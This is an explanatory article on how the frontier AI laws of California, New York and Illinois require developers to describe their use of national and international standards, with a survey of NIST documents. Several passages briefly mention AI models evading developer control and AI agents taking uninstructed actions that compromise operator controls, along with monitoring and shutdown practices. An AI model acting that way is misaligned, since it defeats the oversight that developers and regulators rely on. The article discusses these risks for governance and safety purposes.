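# How Frontier AI Laws Require Developers to Draw on National and International Standards

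## The standards clause in California, New York and Illinois

A frontier AI framework is a public document in which a company that builds very large AI models sets out how it assesses, manages and mitigates the risk that those models will contribute to a catastrophe. Several leading developers wrote such documents voluntarily before any American law required them. California made them compulsory through the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The duty began on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the same pattern. In all three states, the first requirement for a framework's contents is the standards clause, under which the developer must describe how it brings outside standards and best practices into the framework.

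Only a "large frontier developer" has to publish a framework. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It counts as large if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds.

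The framework deals with catastrophic risk, which the three laws define almost identically. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. Harm from information that anyone could find elsewhere does not count, nor does a fall in a company's share value. Most published AI standards are much broader and also deal with matters such as bias and privacy.

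### The wording in each state

California's standards clause is section 22757.12(a)(1) of its Business and Professions Code. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the codified text on Public.Law, requires a large frontier developer to write, implement, comply with and conspicuously publish a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten things. The first is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into the framework.

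The other nine are the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations that follow, the review of both before deployment or extensive internal use, third-party assessment, updates to the framework, cybersecurity for unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model), the response to critical safety incidents, internal governance, and the risks of using models inside the company. Only the standards clause directs the developer to documents and practices that others have established, while the other nine concern how it handles its own models and procedures.

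New York's law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, uses nearly the same words as California's. The legislature passed a first version in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating a follow-up bill to rewrite it. She signed the rewrite on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, sets out this history and describes the Act as using "the same language" as California's on frameworks. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* also describes the frameworks required by the two laws as identical, although in its own summary the developer must explain how it "handles" each item.

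The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires a framework that "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" ten items, where California's law uses "approaches". The standards item matches California's except for a missing hyphen in "industry consensus", so the law firms are right about the list but slightly wrong about the words that introduce it. Handling something arguably means dealing with it, while an approach may be only an attitude. The phrase "in detail" probably matters more than either verb, because a single sentence about standards that passes in California could fall short in New York. This has not been tested, since the New York duty has not yet begun.

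The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's standards clause word for word, using the verb "approaches" and omitting "in detail". *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the Act on 6 July 2026. The framework duty starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the Act takes effect. From that date, a large frontier developer must also hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the section that contains the clause and report whether it has substantially complied. Neither California nor New York has an equivalent audit requirement.

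Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three laws together as a de facto national standard for compliance, reasoning that developers of advanced models will operate in these states and nationwide anyway. A company that wants one framework for all three laws must write its passage on standards in as much detail as New York requires.

### What a standard is, and who issues one

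None of the three laws defines "national standards", "international standards" or "industry-consensus best practices", though California's defines twelve other terms, including "property". A reader therefore has to start from ordinary usage, in which a standard is a document, issued by a recognised body, that sets out agreed requirements or guidance for repeated use. "Agreed" means that the people affected helped settle the text, usually through committees, drafts and votes, and "recognised" means that the issuing body has some accepted authority to settle it.

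The American national body that matters most for AI is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency within the Department of Commerce. Most American standards, though, come from private organisations. The American National Standards Institute accredits many of these organisations and represents the United States in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies. ISO writes its AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission, so their names begin "ISO/IEC". Industry and professional groups also issue documents. Some, such as the engineers' association IEEE, have formal procedures for making standards. Others, such as the Frontier Model Forum, which several large AI developers founded in 2023, publish reports on what their members do or recommend.

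Unlike a law, a standard is voluntary unless a statute, a regulator or a contract makes it binding. The difference between a standard and a guideline is less clear. A guideline gives advice, any organisation can issue one, and it need not contain requirements that an auditor could check a company against. But standards bodies also publish guidance. The NIST document that developers are most likely to cite, the AI Risk Management Framework, is voluntary guidance, so a strict reader could deny that it is a standard.

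A company policy is easier to tell apart because one company writes it and can change it alone. A frontier AI framework starts out as a company policy, but the statutes change its legal status by requiring the developer to comply with what it has published, justify any material change within 30 days, and review the whole framework at least once a year. If a developer's framework promises to follow a voluntary standard, that promise can therefore become enforceable even though the standard itself is not.

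The third category in the clause, industry-consensus best practices, includes practices that are not standards. A practice qualifies if developers broadly accept it, even if no organization issued it and perhaps even if it was never written down.

### Enforcement

In each state, the attorney general seeks the penalty for a missing or defective framework through a civil action. Private parties cannot sue for it.

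| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

The violations are much the same in all three states. A developer is liable if it fails to publish a compliant document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about how it implements its framework, or breaks the framework's terms. The rule on false statements exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. In Illinois, failing to commission the audit is also a violation. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services administers the Act and can make rules.

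These penalties are small for the developers that the laws cover. Even for the smallest, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue. The two earlier states had considered much larger penalties, with a maximum of $10 million at one stage in California's bill, and $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones in New York's original Act.

### Where the clause came from

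SB 53 is the successor to SB 1047, a 2024 bill by Senator Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model, to be able to shut it down, and to submit to third-party audits, all under a new state board. Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice. The group responded in June 2025 with *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which set out principles for legislators without arguing for or against any particular bill.

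The report clearly influenced parts of SB 53. Its fourth principle holds that policymakers can align incentives to protect consumers, use industry expertise and "recognize leading safety practices", and the legislature copied almost all of that sentence into the Act's opening findings. The link to the standards clause is looser. Bommasani and colleagues wanted companies to publish information "informed by clear standards developed by policymakers", whereas the clause leaves the standards to outside bodies and requires the developer to explain its approach to them.

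The bill that followed the report did not contain the clause either. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, lists nine things that a developer's "safety and security protocol", as the bill then called the framework, had to describe "in specific detail". The list included how far outsiders could reproduce the developer's risk assessments, but not standards. The bill mentioned "widely accepted national and international standards" only as something for the attorney general to consider when updating the definition of a large developer. The enacted law keeps a similar provision, but the Department of Technology makes recommendations on the definitions instead.

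California's bill gained its standards clause in early September 2025. A floor analysis of the 2 September text, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), describes a safety and security protocol and mentions no duty to incorporate standards. It also reprints a letter in which the bill's sponsors presented the bill as an alternative to prescribing "specific technical standards" and matched its main parts to four recommendations in the California report: publishing safety protocols, publishing assessments made before deployment, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. The Assembly amended the bill again on 5 September. The staff analysis for the committee's 11 September meeting describes a "frontier AI framework" in place of the protocol, with the standards clause first among ten items. The amended bill dropped the demand for specific detail and the item on reproducibility.

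The staff explained most of the revisions as responses to the bill's opponents. These included the lower penalty, a higher revenue threshold and the removal of independent audits that would have started in 2030. Their list does not mention the standards clause. They kept a sentence from July, before the clause existed, saying that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures, so they evidently did not think the clause required developers to adopt any specific standard.

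The standards clause went from amendment to final passage in eight days, which left little time for questions about it. At the committee hearing, the chair allowed each side two witnesses, with two minutes each, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 7 the next day, and the Senate agreed by 29 to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

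The Act's findings help explain the third item. The legislature declared that the major developers had already made this "an industry best practice" by voluntarily writing, using and publishing such frameworks. It added that not all of them were reporting consistently or sufficiently, and gave this as the reason for a mandate. Wiener had made the same case in a California State Senate press release, which presented the bill as turning the voluntary commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. New York's legislature adopted the finding with minor changes in wording. The Illinois Act has no findings.

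The finding gives only limited guidance on the clause. It identifies one best practice, publishing a framework, which a developer writing a framework is already following. The legislature's complaint about inconsistent reporting suggests that it saw no settled practice in 2025 for what the document should contain. Bommasani and colleagues had similarly concluded three months earlier that the industry "has not yet coalesced around norms for transparency".

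## What the duty to describe incorporation requires

A developer writing about its use of standards has little guidance beyond the clause itself, which requires it to describe how it "approaches" "incorporating" them. Both words are vague, so on the weakest reading a list of titles would be enough, while on the strongest the developer would have to meet every requirement of every standard it names.

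### Four meanings of incorporation

A hypothetical standard, Standard X, requires a company to keep a register of serious risks, put one senior manager in charge of it, and have staff from another department audit it every year. A law requiring developers to incorporate Standard X could mean any of four things.

Naming demands the least, since a framework would pass if it listed Standard X among the documents the developer consulted. Explaining influence demands more, because the developer has to state which parts of Standard X it adopted, where they appear in the framework and, ideally, why it left out the rest. Conformity requires that the register, the manager and the yearly audit all exist and operate as Standard X requires. Certification also requires an accredited auditor to examine the company and confirm in writing that it meets Standard X within a stated scope, which may be as narrow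 as one product line.

A developer can name a standard and explain its influence without conforming to it, because conformity depends on what the company does. A company may write several pages about a standard while meeting few of its requirements, and it may also conform to a standard that its framework never mentions.

### What the wording covers

Merely naming a standard seems too little, because describing how one does something means explaining the manner in which it is done. But the developer has to describe its approach to incorporating standards, which is different from describing what it has done. Paraphrases of the clause tend to omit this distinction. The Governor of California's official announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), refers to how the company "has incorporated" standards. The law firm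 DLA Piper (2025) wrote of "how they incorporate" them, in a comparison that found no such duty in New York's original Act. A developer that had incorporated no standards would have nothing to describe under either paraphrase, but under the enacted wording it would still have an approach to describe, even if that approach was not to incorporate any.

To incorporate something ordinarily means to make it part of a larger whole. Lawyers also use "incorporation by reference" for a stronger device, by which one document adopts another's text as though it had copied it out, but the clause does not itself adopt any text in this way. It requires developers to describe how they incorporate standards into their frontier AI frameworks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) gives the statutory definition of a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols"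 for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. On the natural reading, then, a developer that has incorporated a standard has written or changed one of its protocols because of it, and must describe how. The developer must also follow that protocol, under a separate duty to implement and comply with the framework.

A duty to conform to standards would need different wording, and California's legislature used such wording elsewhere in the same section. In Public.Law's text, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to make the disclosures in the transparency reports they publish with each new model "consistent with, or superior to, industry best practices". This phrase sets a benchmark for what a developer does, and the legislature used it only where it made the benchmark optional. The sentence applies only to disclosures in the transparency reports, so a developer can't rely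 on it to leave standards out of its framework. New York's section on those reports has no equivalent.

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), a July summary of a federal bill, describes frameworks "incorporating" widely accepted practices and "conforming to" minimum requirements set under another section, with a yearly independent audit of compliance. Drafters who used both verbs in one sentence presumably meant different things by them. This supports reading the same distinction into the state law, but only weakly, because a different legislature passed that law a year earlier.

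The text does not require certification, and it mentions neither certificates nor accredited auditors. The yearly audit in Illinois checks whether a developer has complied with the law, and an auditor would consider a cited standard only to check what the developer has promised about it in its framework.

The analysis that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared for 11 September 2025 supports this reading. It says developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks, and "whether" allows a developer to answer that it does not. The same sentence says the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards", but this is weaker evidence because the phrase continues "for these disclosures", so the staff may have meant standards for how to disclose rather than safety standards. The staff later summarised the framework's contents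 as thresholds, mitigations, cybersecurity and incident response, without mentioning standards. A duty to conform to outside standards would have been among the heaviest in the bill, so they are very unlikely to have left it out by accident.

The Senate floor analysis from the same week more plainly contrasts the bill's approach with "dictating safety standards". In the findings in *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature stated an intent "to create more transparency" and added that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care". Staff analyses and findings are evidence of legislative intent but do not bind a court. Here they agree with the text, which requires a developer to explain the influence of standards but not to conform to any.

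### Three invented developers

Three invented companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, show where this reading leads.

Alder writes that it has reviewed the published standards and follows none of them, because none deals adequately with catastrophic risk from frontier models. This probably satisfies California's law, since Alder has described its approach, which is to rely on its own methods, and given a reason for it. The same reasoning would not let a developer write that it applies no mitigations, even though "approaches" governs all ten items in the list. The law defines a framework as a set of protocols to "mitigate catastrophic risks", and a document can meet that definition without outside standards but not without mitigations.

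Alder must also address best practices. It cannot truthfully say it follows none, because the legislature declared that publishing a framework is itself an industry best practice. If Alder cut its passage to "we follow no outside standard", it would not explain how it reached that position. That would be risky in California and would probably not satisfy New York's law, which requires the description to be "in detail".

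Birch lists ten titles without comment, so readers cannot tell which protocol draws on which document. The list is therefore less informative than Alder's refusal, though it looks more diligent. On the reading above, Birch has not met the clause in either state, because it has named standards without describing how it incorporates them.

California's attorney general might still struggle to win the case. The legislature had dropped the demand for "specific detail", and three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, thanked it in a letter for changing "the level of detail required". Birch's lawyers could argue from this history that the legislature accepted brief descriptions. The better answer is that the amendment reduced how much a developer must write but kept the word "how". Birch's position is harder to defend in New York, because the legislature called for "mandatory,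 standardized, and objective disclosures" in its findings for the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and a bare list of ten titles discloses very little.

Cedar promises to conform to Standard X and shows where each requirement appears in its framework. Eight months later it skips the yearly audit. Cedar's description satisfies the clause better than Alder's or Birch's, but only Cedar is clearly in breach. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* makes a large developer liable to the civil penalty if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The law did not require Cedar to conform to any standard, but it penalises Cedar for promising to and then failing to do so. A cautious lawyer might well advise Cedar to make its description more like Birch's.

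### Whether a cited standard becomes binding

The case against Cedar depends on a short argument:

1. A large frontier developer must comply with its own framework.
2. Cedar's framework states that Cedar follows Standard X.
3. Therefore Cedar must follow Standard X.

Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) write in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that the law lets a company choose its standards and methods but requires the company to follow them "once it has laid them out". Anthropic, which supported the bill, likewise told the Assembly committee that developers would be "publicly accountable for the commitments made in their frameworks".

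The first premise nearly quotes the statute, which makes no exception for small lapses. Business groups had asked for at least 60 days to correct a failure and for enforcement to concentrate on material failures. Section 22757.15 grants neither request, although the size of the penalty depends on how severe the violation is. The duty to comply applies only to the parts of a framework that commit the developer to doing something, such as promises and procedures, because a company cannot comply with a report of its own opinions. If Cedar had written only that it found Standard X useful, that sentence could be false, but nothing Cedar did afterwards could breach it.

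Whether the second premise holds depends on the verb, and developers often choose hedged ones. The table applies five wordings to the skipped audit.

| Wording in the framework | What it commits the developer to | Effect of skipping the audit |
|---|---|---|
| "We considered Standard X" | Nothing further | No breach |
| "Our framework is informed by Standard X" | Nothing beyond the framework's own protocols | No breach, unless one of those protocols requires an audit |
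| "We align with Standard X" | Either a general resemblance or each main requirement | Arguable |
| "We follow Standard X" or "We conform to Standard X" | Every requirement that applies | Breach |
| "We hold a certificate for Standard X" | Nothing in future, unless it promises to keep the certificate | Usually no breach, but the statement may become untrue |

A developer that says Standard X "informed" its framework is claiming that it read the standard and that the standard affected what it wrote. Its later conduct cannot contradict that claim. But the developer must still follow the protocols in its own framework. If the framework says that Standard X informed the decision to audit the register every year, the developer has to carry out the audit. The hedged wording frees it only from the requirements of Standard X that it did not write into the framework.

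The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that the standard contains requirements specific enough to violate. Standard X does, since the audit either took place or did not. But much published guidance consists of suggestions and options, and a developer that promised to follow it could hardly break that promise.

A defendant could object that drafters say so expressly when they want an outside standard to bind, as New York's Act does for reports of critical safety incidents but not in its section on frameworks. For those reports, the state's new office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are at least substantially equivalent to New York's. If a developer declares that it intends to use the federal rules, it is treated as meeting the state duty to the extent that it follows those rules, and any failure to follow them "shall constitute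 a violation".

The objection is weaker than it looks. The incident rule lets a developer swap one legal duty for another, so the drafters had to say what happens if the developer fails to meet the substitute. A standard in a framework does not replace a legal duty. The developer's promise to follow it is one of many commitments in the framework, and the general duty to comply covers them all.

The promise binds only while the developer keeps it in the framework. Cedar could have removed its commitment to Standard X before the audit fell due without anyone's permission, as long as it published and justified the change.

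Enforcement also depends on someone noticing a lapse. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California's law has no mechanism for checking whether companies keep their commitments. The attorney general would most likely hear of a skipped audit from an employee. The law protects employees who report a violation if their job involves handling the risk of critical safety incidents, but a late amendment removed contractors from that protection.

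### False statements about standards

A developer can also break the law by misdescribing its relation to a standard. California's section prohibits two kinds of materially false or misleading statements. No frontier developer, whatever its revenue, may make such a statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make one about implementing or complying with their frameworks. A claim to follow a standard could fall under both prohibitions. A smaller company that lied about following a standard would violate the Act but would not face the penalty in section 22757.15, which applies only to large developers.

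Neither California nor New York defines "materially". In ordinary legal usage, a statement is material if it would probably affect a reasonable reader's judgement. A developer's false claim to hold a certificate, offered as proof that it controls catastrophic risk, would very likely meet that test. A true claim can also mislead. If a certificate covers only a company's customer-service product and the company cites it in a passage on biological weapons, readers will wrongly assume that an auditor examined the safeguards described there.

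Hedged verbs such as "informed by" protect a developer less against a charge of making a false statement than against a charge of non-compliance. "Informed by Standard X" is false if nobody who worked on the framework had read Standard X. Birch has the same problem, because listing ten titles in a passage about incorporating standards implies that all ten had some effect. It would be harder to prove that such a falsehood was material, since few readers would rely on so vague a claim.

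Cedar's promise was not false when Cedar made it, provided Cedar meant to keep it. Cedar breached its framework by skipping the audit. It might also make a false statement when it releases its next model, because its transparency report must summarise the steps it took to fulfil the framework for that model. If Cedar reported that it had met Standard X in full, it would commit a second violation.

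The good-faith exception covers a statement only if it was both honest and reasonable. Suppose Cedar's compliance staff believed that the audit had taken place. The exception would probably cover their statement if they had seen what looked like a finished audit report. Merely assuming that the audit had happened would be honest but hardly reasonable.

The exception also applies only to the rule on false statements. An honest and reasonable mistake would excuse what Cedar wrote in its transparency report, but Cedar would still be liable for the missed audit. New York's Act has the same structure.

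### Which edition a citation means

Standards bodies revise their documents. Suppose that two years after Cedar cites Standard X, a new edition adds a duty to compare the risk register with incidents at other companies. If Cedar's citation is a static reference, it covers only the edition in force when Cedar published its framework, so the new duty does not apply. If it is a dynamic reference, it also covers later revisions, so the new duty applies even if Cedar has not changed its framework.

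In ISO's own documents, a reference with a year means only that edition, and a reference without a year means the latest edition. A developer that includes the year therefore has a strong argument that it is citing only that edition. Undated citations are harder to interpret, and neither California nor New York has a rule for them.

The closest thing to guidance is the procedure for changing a framework, which favours the static reading. A developer must publish and justify any material modification it makes. If an undated citation automatically included later revisions, a standards body could change what the framework requires without the developer modifying anything. The developer would then have no clear duty to publish or justify the change, and the public might never learn of it. On the static reading, a new edition enters the framework only when the developer adopts it, and the developer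 must publish and justify that change if it is material.

The drawback is that a developer can keep following a superseded edition, perhaps for longer than a year, since the yearly review requires updates to the framework only "as appropriate". The sixth item in the statutory list already requires developers to describe "any criteria that trigger updates" to their frameworks, and they could partly address the problem by making a new edition of a cited standard one of those criteria.

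Because best practices have no fixed editions, a promise to follow "industry best practice" is hard to read as anything but dynamic. A developer that makes this promise ties its legal duties to whatever practices its competitors come to accept.

### How much detail the description needs

The law firm ZwillGen advises that companies may have to update existing safety protocols to reach "the level of specificity mandated by SB 53". This somewhat overstates what the framework provisions require, because their only express requirement for detail was removed before the bill passed.

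*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report of 10 November on implementing the law, treats the matter as open. It lists "how detailed frontier AI frameworks should be" among California's early design choices, along with which companies to cover and how to triage incident information. Singer, Ziosi and their colleagues expect these choices to shape how the state manages AI risk "for years to come". Several of them know the law well. Scott Singer was also a lead writer of the 2025 California report, and Michael Chen now works at the state's Office of Emergency Services. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic, which has an interest in how detailed the frameworks must be.

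According to the report, under SB 53 the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify what the companies claim. A passage on standards helps with verification only if an official can check it against something. An official could check the claim that Standard X led a developer to adopt the yearly audit in its governance protocol, but would find it almost impossible to check the claim that "leading standards" informed the whole document.

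Developers may withhold some of this detail. California and New York allow redactions that are necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A company might reasonably redact how it used a security standard to protect its model weights, but it would struggle to justify redacting the standard's name.

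California's Act gives no agency the power to make rules on what a framework must contain, so the attorney general's enforcement decisions will probably do the most to settle how much detail is enough. The state's Department of Justice expected its work under the bill to require eight staff and about $2 million a year. That estimate included reviewing incident reports, which the final Act assigns to the Office of Emergency Services. The office that administers New York's Act could define "in detail" by rule before any court has to.

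## National standards: the NIST documents

A developer describing how it incorporates national standards first has to decide which documents are national standards. The obvious candidate is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), but the agency's overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, presents it as a framework "intended for voluntary use" and not as a standard.

### What counts as a national standard

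NIST rarely calls its own documents standards. *Publications*, NIST's catalogue of its cybersecurity documents, uses the word for one series, the Federal Information Processing Standards. It describes the much larger series of Special Publications as guidelines, specifications, recommendations and reference materials. The AI RMF belongs to neither series. It is numbered NIST AI 100-1, and NIST labels the 100s in its AI series "Reports".

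On a strict reading, the definition of a national standard is a better reason to exclude the AI RMF than its label is. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission define a national standard as one that a national standards body has adopted and made available to the public. In the United States that body is the American National Standards Institute, which approves standards written by private organisations. It has not approved the AI RMF. A NIST report on evaluating AI standards likewise refers to the country's "private sector-led approach".

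The broader reading is still probably right for the clause. Congress directed NIST to produce the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, so a recognised body issued it. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), outsiders helped settle the text through a formal request for information, three workshops and public comments on two drafts. The framework is voluntary, but so are nearly all standards. The strict reading would also leave little under "national standards" except American adoptions of international ones, which the clause covers separately. Courts try to avoid readings that make words redundant. Even NIST does not always use the term strictly. In a November bulletin on a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, NIST (2026) wrote that the taxonomy would "inform other standards", which suggests that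 the taxonomy is also a standard.

The choice of reading will rarely determine whether a developer has complied, since a NIST document that is not a national standard may still record an industry-consensus best practice. The choice matters more for a developer that cites nothing. If Alder, the invented company that follows no outside standard, wrote that no national standard deals with catastrophic risk from AI, its statement would be true on the strict reading, but on the broader reading that would depend on what the NIST documents contain.

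### The AI RMF's four functions

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) reproduces the central part of the framework, which consists of 72 short statements called subcategories. Each describes an outcome an organisation should reach, and NIST groups them under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

The Govern function covers policies, duties and culture. Under Govern 2.3, executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. A frontier developer could meet this by naming the executive who must approve each release and keeping a signed record of the evidence the executive saw.

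In the Map stage, an organisation works out what a system is for and what could go wrong. Under Map 5.1, it identifies the likelihood and magnitude of each impact from sources such as public incident reports and the past use of similar systems. A developer worried about cyberattacks might describe a criminal group using the developer's model to break into a power company, then estimate how likely that is and how much damage would follow.

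The Measure function covers testing. Measure 1.3 calls for regular assessments that involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers. A developer could have a separate team repeat the dangerous-capability tests that the training team ran, or pay an outside laboratory to do so.

The Manage function covers acting on the results. Manage 2.4 requires working mechanisms to disengage or deactivate a system whose behaviour is inconsistent with its intended use, and people responsible for those mechanisms. For a frontier developer, that means giving named staff the authority and technical ability to shut down a model at any hour, and rehearsing the shutdown.

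Most frontier developers would do these things, or say they did, without the AI RMF. The state laws already require them to describe their internal governance, their use of third-party assessors and their response to incidents. A developer can therefore write its framework first and find matching subcategories afterwards. On the natural reading of the clause, incorporating the AI RMF means changing protocols because of it, and even a real match would not show that the developer had done so.

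It is also very hard for a developer to breach a promise to "follow the AI RMF", because NIST states that the actions "do not constitute a checklist" and that organisations may select from among the subcategories. Such a promise therefore commits the developer to very little. A promise to meet Manage 2.4 is easier to check, since an investigator could find that nobody on duty was able to switch the model off. NIST has also published a table (a "crosswalk") that matches the subcategories to the clauses of ISO/IEC 42001, the international management-system standard for AI.

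The Core contains little about catastrophic risks. Three consecutive subcategories cover privacy, bias and environmental impact, but none of the 72 mentions weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control. The framework's opening chapter does advise organisations to stop development and deployment safely where catastrophic risks are present, until they can manage those risks sufficiently. But it does not define a catastrophic risk or specify how much management is sufficient.

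Version 1.0 of the AI RMF, from January 2023, is still current, but NIST is revising it. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. Govern 3.1, on diverse teams, is an obvious candidate for rewriting. None of these deletions concerns catastrophic risk, though NIST could make other changes at the same time. A developer that cites the AI RMF should therefore give the version number.

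### Guidance on generative AI and misuse

NIST adapts the AI RMF to particular technologies and sectors through documents called profiles. The most relevant here is the Generative AI Profile, NIST AI 600-1. NIST released it in July 2024, along with other voluntary publications, to meet a deadline in President Biden's executive order on AI (Miller, 2024, *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the profile is final and NIST still lists it among its current resources.

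The profile comes much closer to the subject of the laws than the Core does. One of the twelve risks it lists is easier access to information or design capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also includes suggested actions for individual subcategories. Under Govern 1.3, which concerns how much risk management an organisation needs, one suggestion is to write a test plan and a response policy for such capabilities before developing a highly capable model. A developer could easily show that it had done this and when it had done so.

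The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), or NIST AI 800-1, is narrower still. "Dual-use" means that people can use a model for both beneficial and seriously harmful purposes. The draft covers forecasting misuse, protecting the model from theft, measuring the risk and deciding whether the safeguards are good enough for release. It would probably be the most useful NIST document for a frontier AI framework if NIST had finished it. NIST published the first draft in 2024 and the second in January 2025, with comments on the second open until 15 March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's tracker, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, ends with the close of that consultation. NIST's own list of announcements, which runs to late November 2026, includes the second draft but no final version.

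In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute that wrote the draft as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with a new purpose. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new wording follows Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) gives the new term essentially the old statutory definition of AI, so "SI" in the title of a recent NIST document means AI in general, not a more powerful kind.

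According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center helps industry develop voluntary standards and tests models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". So far, the center has published more about how to test models than about what developers should do with the results. NIST AI 800-2, a draft from early 2026, covers automated benchmark tests. AI 800-3 covers the statistics of evaluations, and AI 800-4 covers monitoring models after release.

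An exception came in October 2026, when CAISSI and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. This definition is close to the statutory category of a model evading its developer's control. The practices include monitoring for unexpected activity, shutting it down, and verifying containment before the agent resumes work. A developer could use them for the part of its framework on critical safety incidents.

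### Security controls for model weights

The seventh item in the state laws' list is the cybersecurity of unreleased model weights, on which NIST has far more detailed material. Its Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of specific security and privacy safeguards, called controls. A developer following the control on least privilege would let only employees who need the weights for their work read or copy them. To follow the control on audit records, the developer would regularly check the access logs for unusual copying.

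An auditor could check a company against controls like these much more easily than against the AI RMF. Many of the controls still contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. The control on audit records, for example, requires regular review but lets the organisation decide how often. A developer that claims to apply SP 800-53 to its weights tells readers much more if it also states which controls it chose and how it filled in the blanks.

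NIST wrote the catalogue for general information systems and is now adapting it to AI through "overlays", which are selections of controls tailored to a particular use. Friedman (2025) reported in *NIST concept paper details plans to develop AI-focused overlays of foundational publications* that the agency planned overlays for five uses of AI, covering components such as model weights. NIST was still preparing them in January 2026, when it planned to give an update at a workshop. It finalised SP 800-218A, a guide to secure software development for generative AI that includes protecting weights from unauthorised access, in July 2024. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* announced a draft of SP 800-239, on the buildings and computer clusters where developers train and store their models. Comments closed on 25 September 2026.

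| NIST document | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF 1.0 | AI risk in general | Final (January 2023), under revision |
| Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) | Risks of generative AI | Final (July 2024) |
| AI 800-1 | Deliberate misuse of powerful models | Second draft (January 2025), never finalised |
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests | Draft, comments closed in March 2026 |
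| SP 800-53 | Security and privacy controls | Final, with AI overlays planned |
| SP 800-218A | Secure development of generative AI | Final (July 2024) |
| Key practices on incidents | AI agents acting outside their instructions | Version 1.0 (October 2026) |
| SP 2400-801 | Measuring uplift | Draft, comments open until 22 February 2027 |

### An example: help with biological weapons

The last document in the table concerns "uplift", or how much more a person can achieve with a model than without it. The usual worry is biological weapons, an example of a subject on which NIST has written but developers must still decide a lot for themselves.

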